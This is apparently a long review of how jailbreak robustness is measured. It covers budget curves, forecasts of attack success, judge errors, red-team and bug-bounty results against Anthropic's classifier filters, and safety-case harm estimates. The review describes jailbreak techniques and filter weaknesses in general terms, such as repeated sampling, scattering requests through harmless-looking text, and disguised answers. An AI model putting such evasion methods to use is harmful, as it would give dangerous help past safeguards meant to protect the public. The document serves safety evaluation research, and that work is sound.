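He et al. object to expressing an attacker's whole budget as total computation because its parts aren't interchangeable. An attacker can rent more chips, but can't necessarily regain access to a model after a ban. Two attacks that use the same computation can therefore expose the attacker to very different risks. For example, Ehghaghi et al. tested transfer by developing attacks on one open-weight model and trying them on another, where 15% worked. If the target were a hosted model, the attacker would do most of the computation privately, and the company would see only the final attempts.

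Menon and Cheng agree that calls matter because a company can observe them. But a count of calls treats every call as equally risky for the attacker, although a company is more likely to notice an obviously harmful request than a well-disguised one. None of these five measures includes the possibility that the company closes the attacker's account during the attack. Clymer and colleagues come closer by adding the delay from bans to the time an attack takes.

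Dollars are the easiest unit for a manager or official to understand, but dollar estimates change for reasons unrelated to safety. Timm and colleagues' formula multiplies by the price per attempt, so if a company halves its price, the estimated cost of a jailbreak also halves, and a model that costs twice as much to use looks twice as well protected. A daily limit on calls doesn't affect the estimate, though it could lengthen an attacker's search from an afternoon to weeks. Readers need the number of attempts as well as the price to tell whether the safeguards have improved.

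FAR.AI has withheld details of the successful jailbreaks from its public report and gives the full version to governments, developers and established researchers on request. This is sensible, but it prevents most readers from repeating the search. The launch statement also warns that the figures reflect an attacker with FAR.AI's tools and aren't market prices.

### Should a curve become one number?

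There are good reasons to want a single number. Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise their curves because it is difficult to compare many models by looking at plots. A buyer choosing among ten models needs some way to rank them, and a developer has to choose at least one point on the curve to set a threshold for release.

However, different summaries of the same curves can rank attacks differently. In He and colleagues' results, the attack that develops its most promising attempts used 40.3 calls per request, slightly fewer than the 42.5 used by random changes. Dividing by the success rates reverses the order, with about 57 calls per success for the first attack and 52 for random changes. An attacker who needs answers to particular requests may care more about calls per request, while one who will take any successes available may care more about calls per success.

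An average success rate also hides differences between attackers. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts, or about one in 36, succeeded. But only 1,179 participants (26%) ever succeeded, even though the average participant made more than 1,200 attempts.

Gray Swan's tracker also reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds against a model. For chemical misuse, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. These figures are useful because the budget is clear and 54 models have a score on the same test. They don't show which model would do better after 100 attempts, since the attack-success curves might cross, as password-guessing curves do.

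The most defensible single number is a success rate at a stated budget, or the budget needed to reach a stated success rate, with the budget or rate chosen to fit a particular attacker. A company that reliably closes accounts after 20 suspicious calls has good reason to report success within 20 calls. That figure would be of little use for an open-weight model, whose attackers can make as many calls as their computers allow. If the company also publishes the full curve of success rate against budget, readers concerned about a different attacker can find the figure that fits.

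Summaries that combine success and effort are harder to defend because they require a decision about how to weigh one against the other. Menon and Cheng's factor of 0.2 is one such weighting. A cost per success also involves one, because it treats two successes at half the price as equal to one at full price. The Frontier Model Forum rating that Ferreira describes requires a similar decision about how to weigh how easy a jailbreak is to use against how much harm it enables. Reasonable people could choose different weights, and they need the separate figures to check how much the choice matters.

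## What can a test say about attacks and budgets it did not try?

A budget curve ends at the largest budget the testers tried. An attacker may go beyond that budget or use an attack the testers never tried. Statistical methods can help predict the effect of more tries with the same attack, but they are much less useful for predicting the effect of different attacks.

### The same rate on one try

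Suppose each try at request *i* succeeds with a fixed probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, whatever happened on earlier tries. All *k* tries then fail with probability (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the expected success rate over *n* requests is

ASR@*k* = (1/*n*) Σ [1 − (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*k*</sup>]

The table applies this formula to two invented models that both have a success rate of 1% on one try.

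| Tries per request | Every request has a 1% chance | Half have a 2% chance, half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

Even a test with ten tries would hardly distinguish these two models, but an attacker with 1,000 tries would succeed on every request with one model and on only half with the other.

The same thing happens with real models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, varied the temperature of Llama 2 models, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At most temperatures, about 20% of 100 harmful requests succeeded on a single try. But the share that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the temperature, because the extra randomness gave some requests a small chance of succeeding when they previously had practically none.

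In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, and none succeeded on one try. When they sent each request 100 times at an ordinary temperature, half of the requests got at least one harmful response by the lowest of three judges' counts, and 42% did by an informal check by hand.

The formula assumes that the tries really differ. If a model always answers the same input in the same way, 100 identical tries are worth no more than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) raises this problem for tests that store many responses and use them to estimate how an attacker with fewer tries would do. If *s* of *M* stored tries succeeded, the chance that a random *N* of them include a success is exactly

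1 − C(*M* − *s*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*)

where C(*M*, *N*) is the number of ways to choose *N* tries from *M*. With two successes in 100 stored tries, ten tries have a 19% chance. This describes a real attacker only if the tries are genuinely different, and it gives no answer for more than *M* tries.

### Forecasting larger budgets

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found a regular pattern when they made up to 10,000 randomly varied tries at each of 159 requests. For most of the models they tested, all of them now old, the success rate after *N* tries roughly followed a power law:

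−log ASR = *aN*<sup>−*b*</sup>

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model. If *b* is 0.3, ten times as many tries halves the left-hand side, so the new success rate is the square root of the old one. A rate of 20% after 100 tries would become 45% after 1,000 and 67% after 10,000.

Hughes and colleagues forecast the success rate of text attacks after 10,000 tries from only the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with a high final rate, so a developer who relied on them would have thought those models safer than they were.

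A power law is surprising here because, for any single request, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that the average over requests can still follow a power law, because some requests have an extremely small chance of success per try and these dominate the average once the easier ones have succeeded. The average follows a power law with exponent *b* only if the density of requests with per-try success chance *p* is proportional to *p*<sup>*b*−1</sup> when *p* is small. Llama 3 8B was an exception that fits this explanation. Every request to it succeeded within the budget, and its success rate rose faster than any power law.

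A forecast therefore depends on the hardest requests, which are the ones a test measures least well. With 100 tries per request, a tester can't distinguish a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per try from a 1 in a million chance, since both will usually produce no successes. Bonneau had a comparable problem with passwords that appeared only once in his sample, though none of these papers makes that comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues count the requests below this limit and fit a distribution of success chances to all the requests together. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a line to the success rates.

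Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use a similar idea in a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate its shape from *n* tries per request. One of its parameters, *α*, determines how quickly the share of surviving requests shrinks:

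ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*) × (*n*/*N*)<sup>*α*</sup>

For example, if half of the requests survive 100 tries and *α* is 0.4, about 20% should survive 1,000.

SABER predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries per request from the results of the first 100, with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for repeated tries, had a mean error of 12.04 points. Its estimates tend to be too low because it gives any request with no success in 100 tries a zero chance of ever succeeding.

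Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that survival doesn't follow a fixed power law. He made up to 10,000 tries per request and measured the exponent, which is how steeply the share of surviving requests was falling, at each budget. It rose from 0.1 after two tries to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. His own statistical model assumes fewer extremely hard requests than a beta distribution does, so its exponent keeps rising. He fitted it to at most 100 variations of each request and used it to predict survival at larger budgets. On two language models, its estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and almost 2 for the beta distribution. But he tested only small open-weight models, and most of his variations added noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which someone using a hosted model couldn't do.

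Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that prompt injection can change slow polynomial growth in attack success into exponential growth. Biroli also saw an exponential phase, but he attributes it to the size of the test set. Once only the hardest of his 400 requests was still refused, the curve described that request alone, and the chance that a single request is still refused always falls exponentially with more attempts. This explains his data well, but he didn't test injected prompts. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* proposes a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then levels off.

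Given these results, extending a curve to ten times the tested budget seems reasonable, provided the attack, model, judge and requests stay the same. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values hold only for one such combination. A forecast for 1,000 times the budget would depend mostly on the curve shape the forecaster assumed.

### Requests that outlast the test

When a request is still unbroken at the end of a test, the tester knows only that breaking it would take a larger budget than the test had. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Under the stricter of Biroli's labels, as many as 43 of 400 requests remained unbroken after all the tries.

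Censoring makes the average number of calls needed to break a request unreliable. In the earlier example of a budget curve, counting the four unbroken requests at the full 20 calls each gave an average of 11.1 calls. Leaving them out would give 5.2. If each would have taken 1,000 calls, the average is about 403, and if one is impossible to break, there is no finite average. The test results don't show which of these is true. They do show that the attacker broke half of the requests within four calls, and this holds however many calls the unbroken requests would have taken.

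Leaving out the hardest requests makes a model look weaker than it is. When Biroli dropped requests with too few successes to analyse individually, the typical chance of success per try against Llama 3.1 8B appeared to be about 13% instead of 6%.

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, handle censoring with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. In their tests, an attacking model tries up to ten plans for getting an AI agent to complete a harmful task. They plot a discovery curve, which shows the share of tasks for which a plan has succeeded so far. They also estimate the hazard, which is the chance that the next plan succeeds if all the earlier ones have failed. Neither measure requires them to make up a number of plans for the tasks where none succeeded.

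One way to summarise a discovery curve is to add up its height after each plan. Suppose two agents both reach 60% after three plans. If the first was already at 60% after one plan, its total is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8. If the second went from 0% to 20% to 60%, its total is 0 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The lower total means that the second agent resisted for longer. The total covers only the plans tried, so it can't show what further plans would have done.

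### How judge errors add up

Even rare judge errors add up over many tries, as with Timm and colleagues' judge. If a judge wrongly reports success on 1% of tries, independently each time, 63% of requests will appear broken after 100 tries even if no try succeeds. The first invented model above has exactly the same curve, so we can't tell from the curve alone whether a model is weak or is perfect but scored by a slightly unreliable judge.

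*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with 6,642 human labels. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than chance on average. However, people labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded most obvious refusals. The result therefore applies to difficult cases and is weak evidence of a judge's accuracy on all responses.

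These difficult cases matter a lot when a single flagged response counts as a success. In one comparison, an attack that makes many random tries had the highest reported success rate, but it ranked lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people had confirmed as harmful. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests almost all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

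Judges can also flag harmless responses while missing harmful ones. Biroli's two judges flagged 4.4% and 0.3% of the same responses. In a blind check of 500 responses, he found that only 14% of the first judge's flags were correct, compared with 79% of the second's. But about 3% of the responses that both judges had passed were harmful. Since the judges passed most responses, they may have missed more harmful ones than they caught.

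Some of a judge's errors are random, so its verdict may change when it is given the same response again. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a success only if the judge labels the response harmful every time. This removes many random errors but not mistakes that the judge makes consistently. It can also discard real successes. A judge that labels a particular harmful response correctly 90% of the time would do so five times in a row only 59% of the time.

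False successes don't explain the whole rise in success rate with repeated tries, though. Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged response by hand and still found a 78% success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 10,000 tries. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also corrects for false successes and finds that repeated sampling remains highly effective. The correction often affected repeated sampling less than single tries, because most runs had produced several harmful responses.

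### When can two success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and they must measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity).

Published comparisons don't always meet the first condition. A 2023 paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack, which had 392 responses per request, and 31% for a gradient-based attack, which had one. Even an attack with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed on 98% of requests if it had 392 responses for each.

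Unequal budgets can also make elaborate attacks look better than they are. Another study gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request but gave plain requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request to Llama 2 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88%, and most had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But an attack scored on the best of 50 tries should at least beat the same plain request sent 50 times.

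The ranking of two attacks can also reverse, as it did in He and colleagues' tests. When Nguyen and colleagues tested the model Vicuna, a rewriting attack beat a fictional-scenario attack by 64% to 32%. When they limited each attack to five responses per request, the fictional-scenario attack won by 66% to 16%. They also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

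Even with equal budgets, the judge may make different errors on different models. The expected success rate is

reported rate = *t* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

where *t* is the share of real successes that the judge catches and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. If *t* is 76% and *f* is 16% for one model, its reported rate is 46%. If they are 90% and 30% for the other, its reported rate is 60%. The models are equally robust, but one looks much weaker.

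The definition of success can matter more than any of this. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. When they counted every response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, the attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases, the best of eight attacks. When they instead used a language-model judge that also assessed how specific and convincing the answer was, it succeeded in 2.7% and came last. They checked 50 responses from Vicuna, and 31 only translated the request back into English.

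The requests used in a test may not be harmful. The study of 17 methods included ten requests about political activities that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the rules clearly prohibited answering one of them and clearly allowed answering two, while the other seven were borderline. A high attack success rate on such requests doesn't show that a model is unsafe.

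### What a failed attack shows

If *n* independent tries all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because a success rate of *p* would produce *n* failures with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which equals 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a rate of 1% in this way takes 299 tries.

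If a tester makes 1,000 tries without a success, the success rate could still be 0.3% per try. At that rate, an attacker who made another 1,000 tries would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To be 95% confident that this attacker's chance of succeeding is below 5%, the tester would need about 58,000 tries without a success.

The limit also applies only to the average over requests. Suppose the 1,000 tries were ten at each of 100 requests. If each try at one of those requests had a 20% chance of success, all ten would still fail about 11% of the time.

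Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change someone's beliefs. Suppose a model gives harmful responses either at some rate or at half that rate. If the higher rate is 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the higher rate is 0.1%, it multiplies them by only 1.3. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result on 100,000 prompts wouldn't double the odds. Clean results are therefore good evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones. Kaur doesn't claim to know which kinds of serious misuse are that rare.

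The same reasoning applies to red teams. Suppose a team would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold. If it would instead break 85% of safe systems, even five independent failures would raise the odds less than eightfold. The strength of this evidence depends on how differently the team performs against safe and unsafe systems, which its success rate alone doesn't show. Kaur chose these figures only to illustrate the logic, and a tester would need real ones to apply it.

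These calculations also require independent tries, but a person who invents new attacks learns from each failure. People on the same team may have the same ideas, so 100 failures might amount to only a few different attacks. The next attacker may think of something that nobody on the team would have. Blocki and Liu could put limits on how well an ideal password guesser could do because they had independent samples from the distribution of passwords, but nobody can sample future jailbreaks that way.

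A successful attack sets an upper limit on the effort the best attack needs, but a failed attack sets no lower limit. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 tries per request to reach 74% success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 274 when they combined their attack with another known technique. Taking 6,000 tries as a measure of the model's strength would have overestimated it more than twentyfold.

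Attackers also improve. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* covers more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. A new model may resist every attacking model available at its release and still fail against one released a year later. A developer would therefore need to repeat the test as stronger attackers appear.

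## What have tests of deployed safeguards found, and how do they inform release?

Some developers and governments repeat their tests as models and attacks improve, and publish part of what they find. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers two years of testing, including attacks on safeguards that the Institute carried out in partnership with leading companies. Its experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, though the search took longer for some systems than for others.

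### Ten minutes or seven hours

The Institute compared the safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on the first model, and it worked on 98% of requests for help with biological misuse. The second model took the experts over seven hours and required a new, more complex attack, which worked on 89%. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the increase in time as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

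The seven hours include the time spent inventing an attack, while the ten minutes were spent using a public one that somebody else had invented. Anyone who obtained the seven-hour attack could probably use it in minutes too, until the company blocked it. The Institute also gives only one time per model, with no range. It doesn't name the models or say that the same company made both, so part of the 40-fold difference may be a difference between companies. Xander Davies, who leads the Institute's red team, calls time to break a model "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*.

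Still, the differences are large, and they appear in several comparisons:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier and later model, biological requests | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Two companies' recent models, biological requests | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Same model, other harmful requests and biological requests | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Open-weight model and well-defended hosted model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

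The third row shows how a company can publish results showing that a new model is very hard to break, and people can still post jailbreaks for it on social media within days. Davies points out that the results and the posts can both be right, because the company tested the few kinds of request it defends most heavily and the posts concern other kinds.

The Institute attributes the longer times to the effort companies put into defences. Greater general ability alone does not make a model much harder to break. In a public contest the Institute ran with Gray Swan, differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models.

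The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the Institute's red team was still breaking new models, and got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The seven hours in the earlier report were for biology, which companies usually defend best, so a similar time for hacking may mean that at least one company had extended strong protection to another area. In February, the AI Security Institute had also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If programs do more of the search, expert hours will become a poorer measure of the resources an attack requires.

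A safeguard that experts always break may still be useful. The Institute argues that any given ability becomes cheaper to build into a model over time, so someone will eventually offer it without safeguards. Good safeguards on the most capable models delay that point. During the delay, which the Institute calls an adaptation buffer, defenders can use the same ability to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws. On this view, a safeguard's value depends on how much time it gives defenders. Knowing that an expert can break it in a few hours is little help in estimating that time unless one also knows how many such experts want to cause harm.

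### Thousands of hours against one filter

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published more about its own filters than the Institute has about any single system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an input filter and an output filter trained from a written list of allowed and forbidden topics. A language model uses the list to generate many example requests and answers, and the filters learn from these. The output filter checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway.

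To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding faults. Participants had two months to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent a total of about 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and nobody got more than six with a level of detail similar to the unprotected model's.

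In one report, an apparent universal jailbreak turned out to result from a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had flagged an answer. A real attacker could have used this fault, but a test of the filter alone would have missed it.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the researchers built a milder version and tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of attacks succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them. The filters raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased computing costs by 23.7%. Neither version had all the evidence a company would want, because people had spent thousands of hours attacking the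 impractical prototype but the milder version had faced only a stored set of prompts.

In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons in detail. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did after that. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because it needed changes from question to question and parts of the answer to the last one. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

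Anthropic lists two ways the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, while in practice it could update them and watch for accounts that repeatedly triggered them. However, a real attacker has more than a week.

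Thousands of hours in a bounty and seven hours in the Institute's laboratory can't be compared directly as measures of protection, because the units differ. The 3,700 hours are a total for 339 people, or about 11 hours each, and the bounty's 4,720 hours are a total for 183 people, or about 26 hours each. A large total shows that many people tried, but not what one skilled person could do in 200 hours. That person may be the greater danger, since one universal jailbreak is enough for everyone who obtains it.

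### Four versions of the filter

Later testing found two weaknesses in these filters. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless-looking text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless on its own. Attackers who get past the filter this way receive worse help, because the model performs less well while following such attacks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two of them in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, using a test of graduate-level science. Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. The gap between those two results suggests that someone could find an attack that lowers performance less.

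Cunningham and colleagues responded with a filter that evaluates the request and the answer together. To save computation, they put a less intensive check before it and sent only suspicious conversations to the full filter. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity to detect signs of harmful content.

They paid people to attack each version with eight questions about weapons. A high-risk break is an attack that answers more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

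| Version | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Breaks per 100,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Filter's computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small filter, then large filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

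Four of the 13 breaks found in the first version got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours by their finders' own account. One break in the second version also did this, after 100 hours. Testers found no break that did this in the last two versions. The only break in the final version took 30 hours, out of about 1,736 hours of testing in all.

Cunningham and colleagues call the final version the most robust, and its break rate is the lowest in the table, but that rate rests on a single break in 198,000 attempts. If the final version had been as weak as the first, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 breaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it had been as weak as the third, the chance of one or none would have been about 48%. These calculations treat every attempt as independent, which overstates the evidence, since one person's attempts resemble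 each other. The bounties' questions and rewards also changed between the second version and the third. The breaks are therefore moderate evidence of progress since the first version and no real evidence that the last step improved robustness, although the saving in computation is beyond doubt.

According to a footnote in the same paper, bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the third version, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final version could also have a universal jailbreak even if bounty participants found none.

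The drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the final version's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. In the paper's table, Cunningham and colleagues list their own build of the earlier design at 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate versions in the table refuse less than the final one.

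The researchers also used stored attacks, about 7,000 conversations from earlier red-teaming, to choose among probe designs. The best probe let about 1.4% of these attacks through. This is a sensible use of a fixed set, and the researchers relied on people for their conclusions about strength.

### A reported bypass and a suspended model

By 2026, results like these had begun to affect whether a model was available. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stricter safeguards. When its filters detect a dangerous request about hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In its system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe the model's abilities and tests, Anthropic reports that Fable therefore performs about as well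 as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks.

The card reports both the effort and the outcome for several safeguard tests. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, participants in a public bug bounty made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak but did find two for particular tasks, which Anthropic described as simpler and useful for defence as well as attack. A private bounty received 2,000 submissions, none of them a jailbreak. The firm 10a Labs tried for 20 hours and failed to create ransomware with Opus 4.8 behind Fable's safeguards.

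Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with prompts alone. Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes. Then the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On June 12, three days after the launch, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

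Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass had given nobody a new ability, because several weaker models could find the same flaws and all eight that the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic reports that researchers from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

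This account comes from the company with the most to gain from it. But the episode shows that a count of hours and attempts isn't enough to decide how a government should respond to a reported break. The bounty results were compatible with the Amazon report, because they ruled out at most a universal jailbreak, and the bounty had also found two narrower ones. The two sides had no agreed way to decide whether another narrow jailbreak was serious.

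Anthropic has since published a draft scale for that purpose, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. It combines the three factors in the Frontier Model Forum's proposed rating (ability gained, breadth and ease of use) with how easily others can find the jailbreak. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond what their existing tools provide scores 0, regardless of the other factors. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. It would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

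The scale makes severity depend on the rest of the market, which seems right, but it also lets a developer defend a weak safeguard by pointing to competitors' weaker ones. It can also make public statements hard to interpret. Anthropic states in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, that it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. "Critical" is the top level, so this would be true even if somebody had found a jailbreak one level below. The summary also omits how many hours the search took, so it is less informative on this point than the June results.

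### From red-team hours to expected harm

The number of hours testers spend and breaks they find can inform a release decision only if somebody can say how many are enough. Developers increasingly argue this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes a case based on what the model can't do from one based on the measures that control it. The first works only while the model lacks dangerous abilities, so once the model has them, the case has to rest on the safeguards.

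Anthropic made an argument of this second kind in May 2025, when it adopted stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. In its report, Anthropic describes the threat, the safeguards and the evidence, then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient overall. Part of the evidence came from large-scale red-teaming of earlier versions of the filters. The company also paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks in filters it had not yet released, a program it announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

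In their example safety case, Clymer and colleagues go further and calculate expected harm. Their hypothetical developer has a red team attack the safeguards and then works through five steps:

1. For each tester, it plots the number of harmful requests answered against the time spent evading safeguards, including the delay from bans. It combines the plots into one smooth curve and extends it beyond the range tested. This gives *E*(*r*), the time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests.
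2. Experts estimate how likely a novice is to cause large-scale harm after working for a time *t*, first without the assistant and then with an assistant that has no safeguards. They base the second estimate on tests of the model's abilities.
3. They estimate how long people who attempt this are willing to continue before giving up.
4. The developer slows the attacker down by the evasion time. If an unprotected assistant would answer *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days without safeguards and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with them. The novice's chance of success after the longer time is what it would have been after the shorter time without safeguards.
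5. It calculates the expected harm per year with and without the assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds, and the developer compares it with a threshold fixed in advance.

The formula for expected harm is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people persist. (For the case with no assistant, the published formula contains the success curve for an unprotected assistant, which must be a misprint, since the difference would otherwise be meaningless.)

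Suppose, for example, that 100 people a year make an attempt. Eighty give up after one month and the other 20 after four. With an unprotected assistant, the chance of success is zero after half a month, 1% after one month, 4% after two and 10% after four. Safeguards double the time everything takes, so four months of work with them gives the same chance of success as two months without them.

| | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
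|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after one month | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Chance of success after four months | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Successes added by the assistant | None | 2.6 | 0.6 |

If each success causes $10 million of damage, the unprotected assistant adds $26 million a year and the protected one $6 million. With a threshold of $10 million, the developer could release only the protected one. The safeguards lower the harm only by slowing people down. They prevent 2.0 successes a year, of which 0.8 would have come from the 80 people who give up after one month and 1.2 from the 20 who give up after four months.

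Attack success rates and bounty hours don't include this step. It also shows why the same number of hours can be plenty for one threat and useless for another. A one-month delay would stop the 80 people who give up after a month but would hardly hinder someone prepared to spend two years.

The developer must keep updating the estimate after release, since many more people can then look for jailbreaks. For the argument to hold, the forecast for the following month must stay below the threshold, because the developer allows itself a month to respond. Breaks may be too rare to show how well daily patching works, so Clymer and colleagues suggest making variations of each one, giving them to different testers and seeing how long each variation lasts. After a real report in June 2026, Anthropic trained the new filter and restored access in under three weeks, which suggests a month can be realistic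 for a single known technique.

### The weakest assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their calculation and acknowledge that some are false. They argue that a developer can make every assumption conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk. This is easier for some assumptions than for others.

The result is proportional to both the number of attempts and the damage from each one. If the example had 1,000 attempts instead of 100, the protected assistant would add $60 million in damage a year instead of $6 million and fail the test, even with the same red-team results. Both quantities are experts' estimates, like much else in the safety case. A developer could choose a very high number to be safe, but Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations may "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. They call producing reliable estimates without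 being extremely conservative an important problem for future work.

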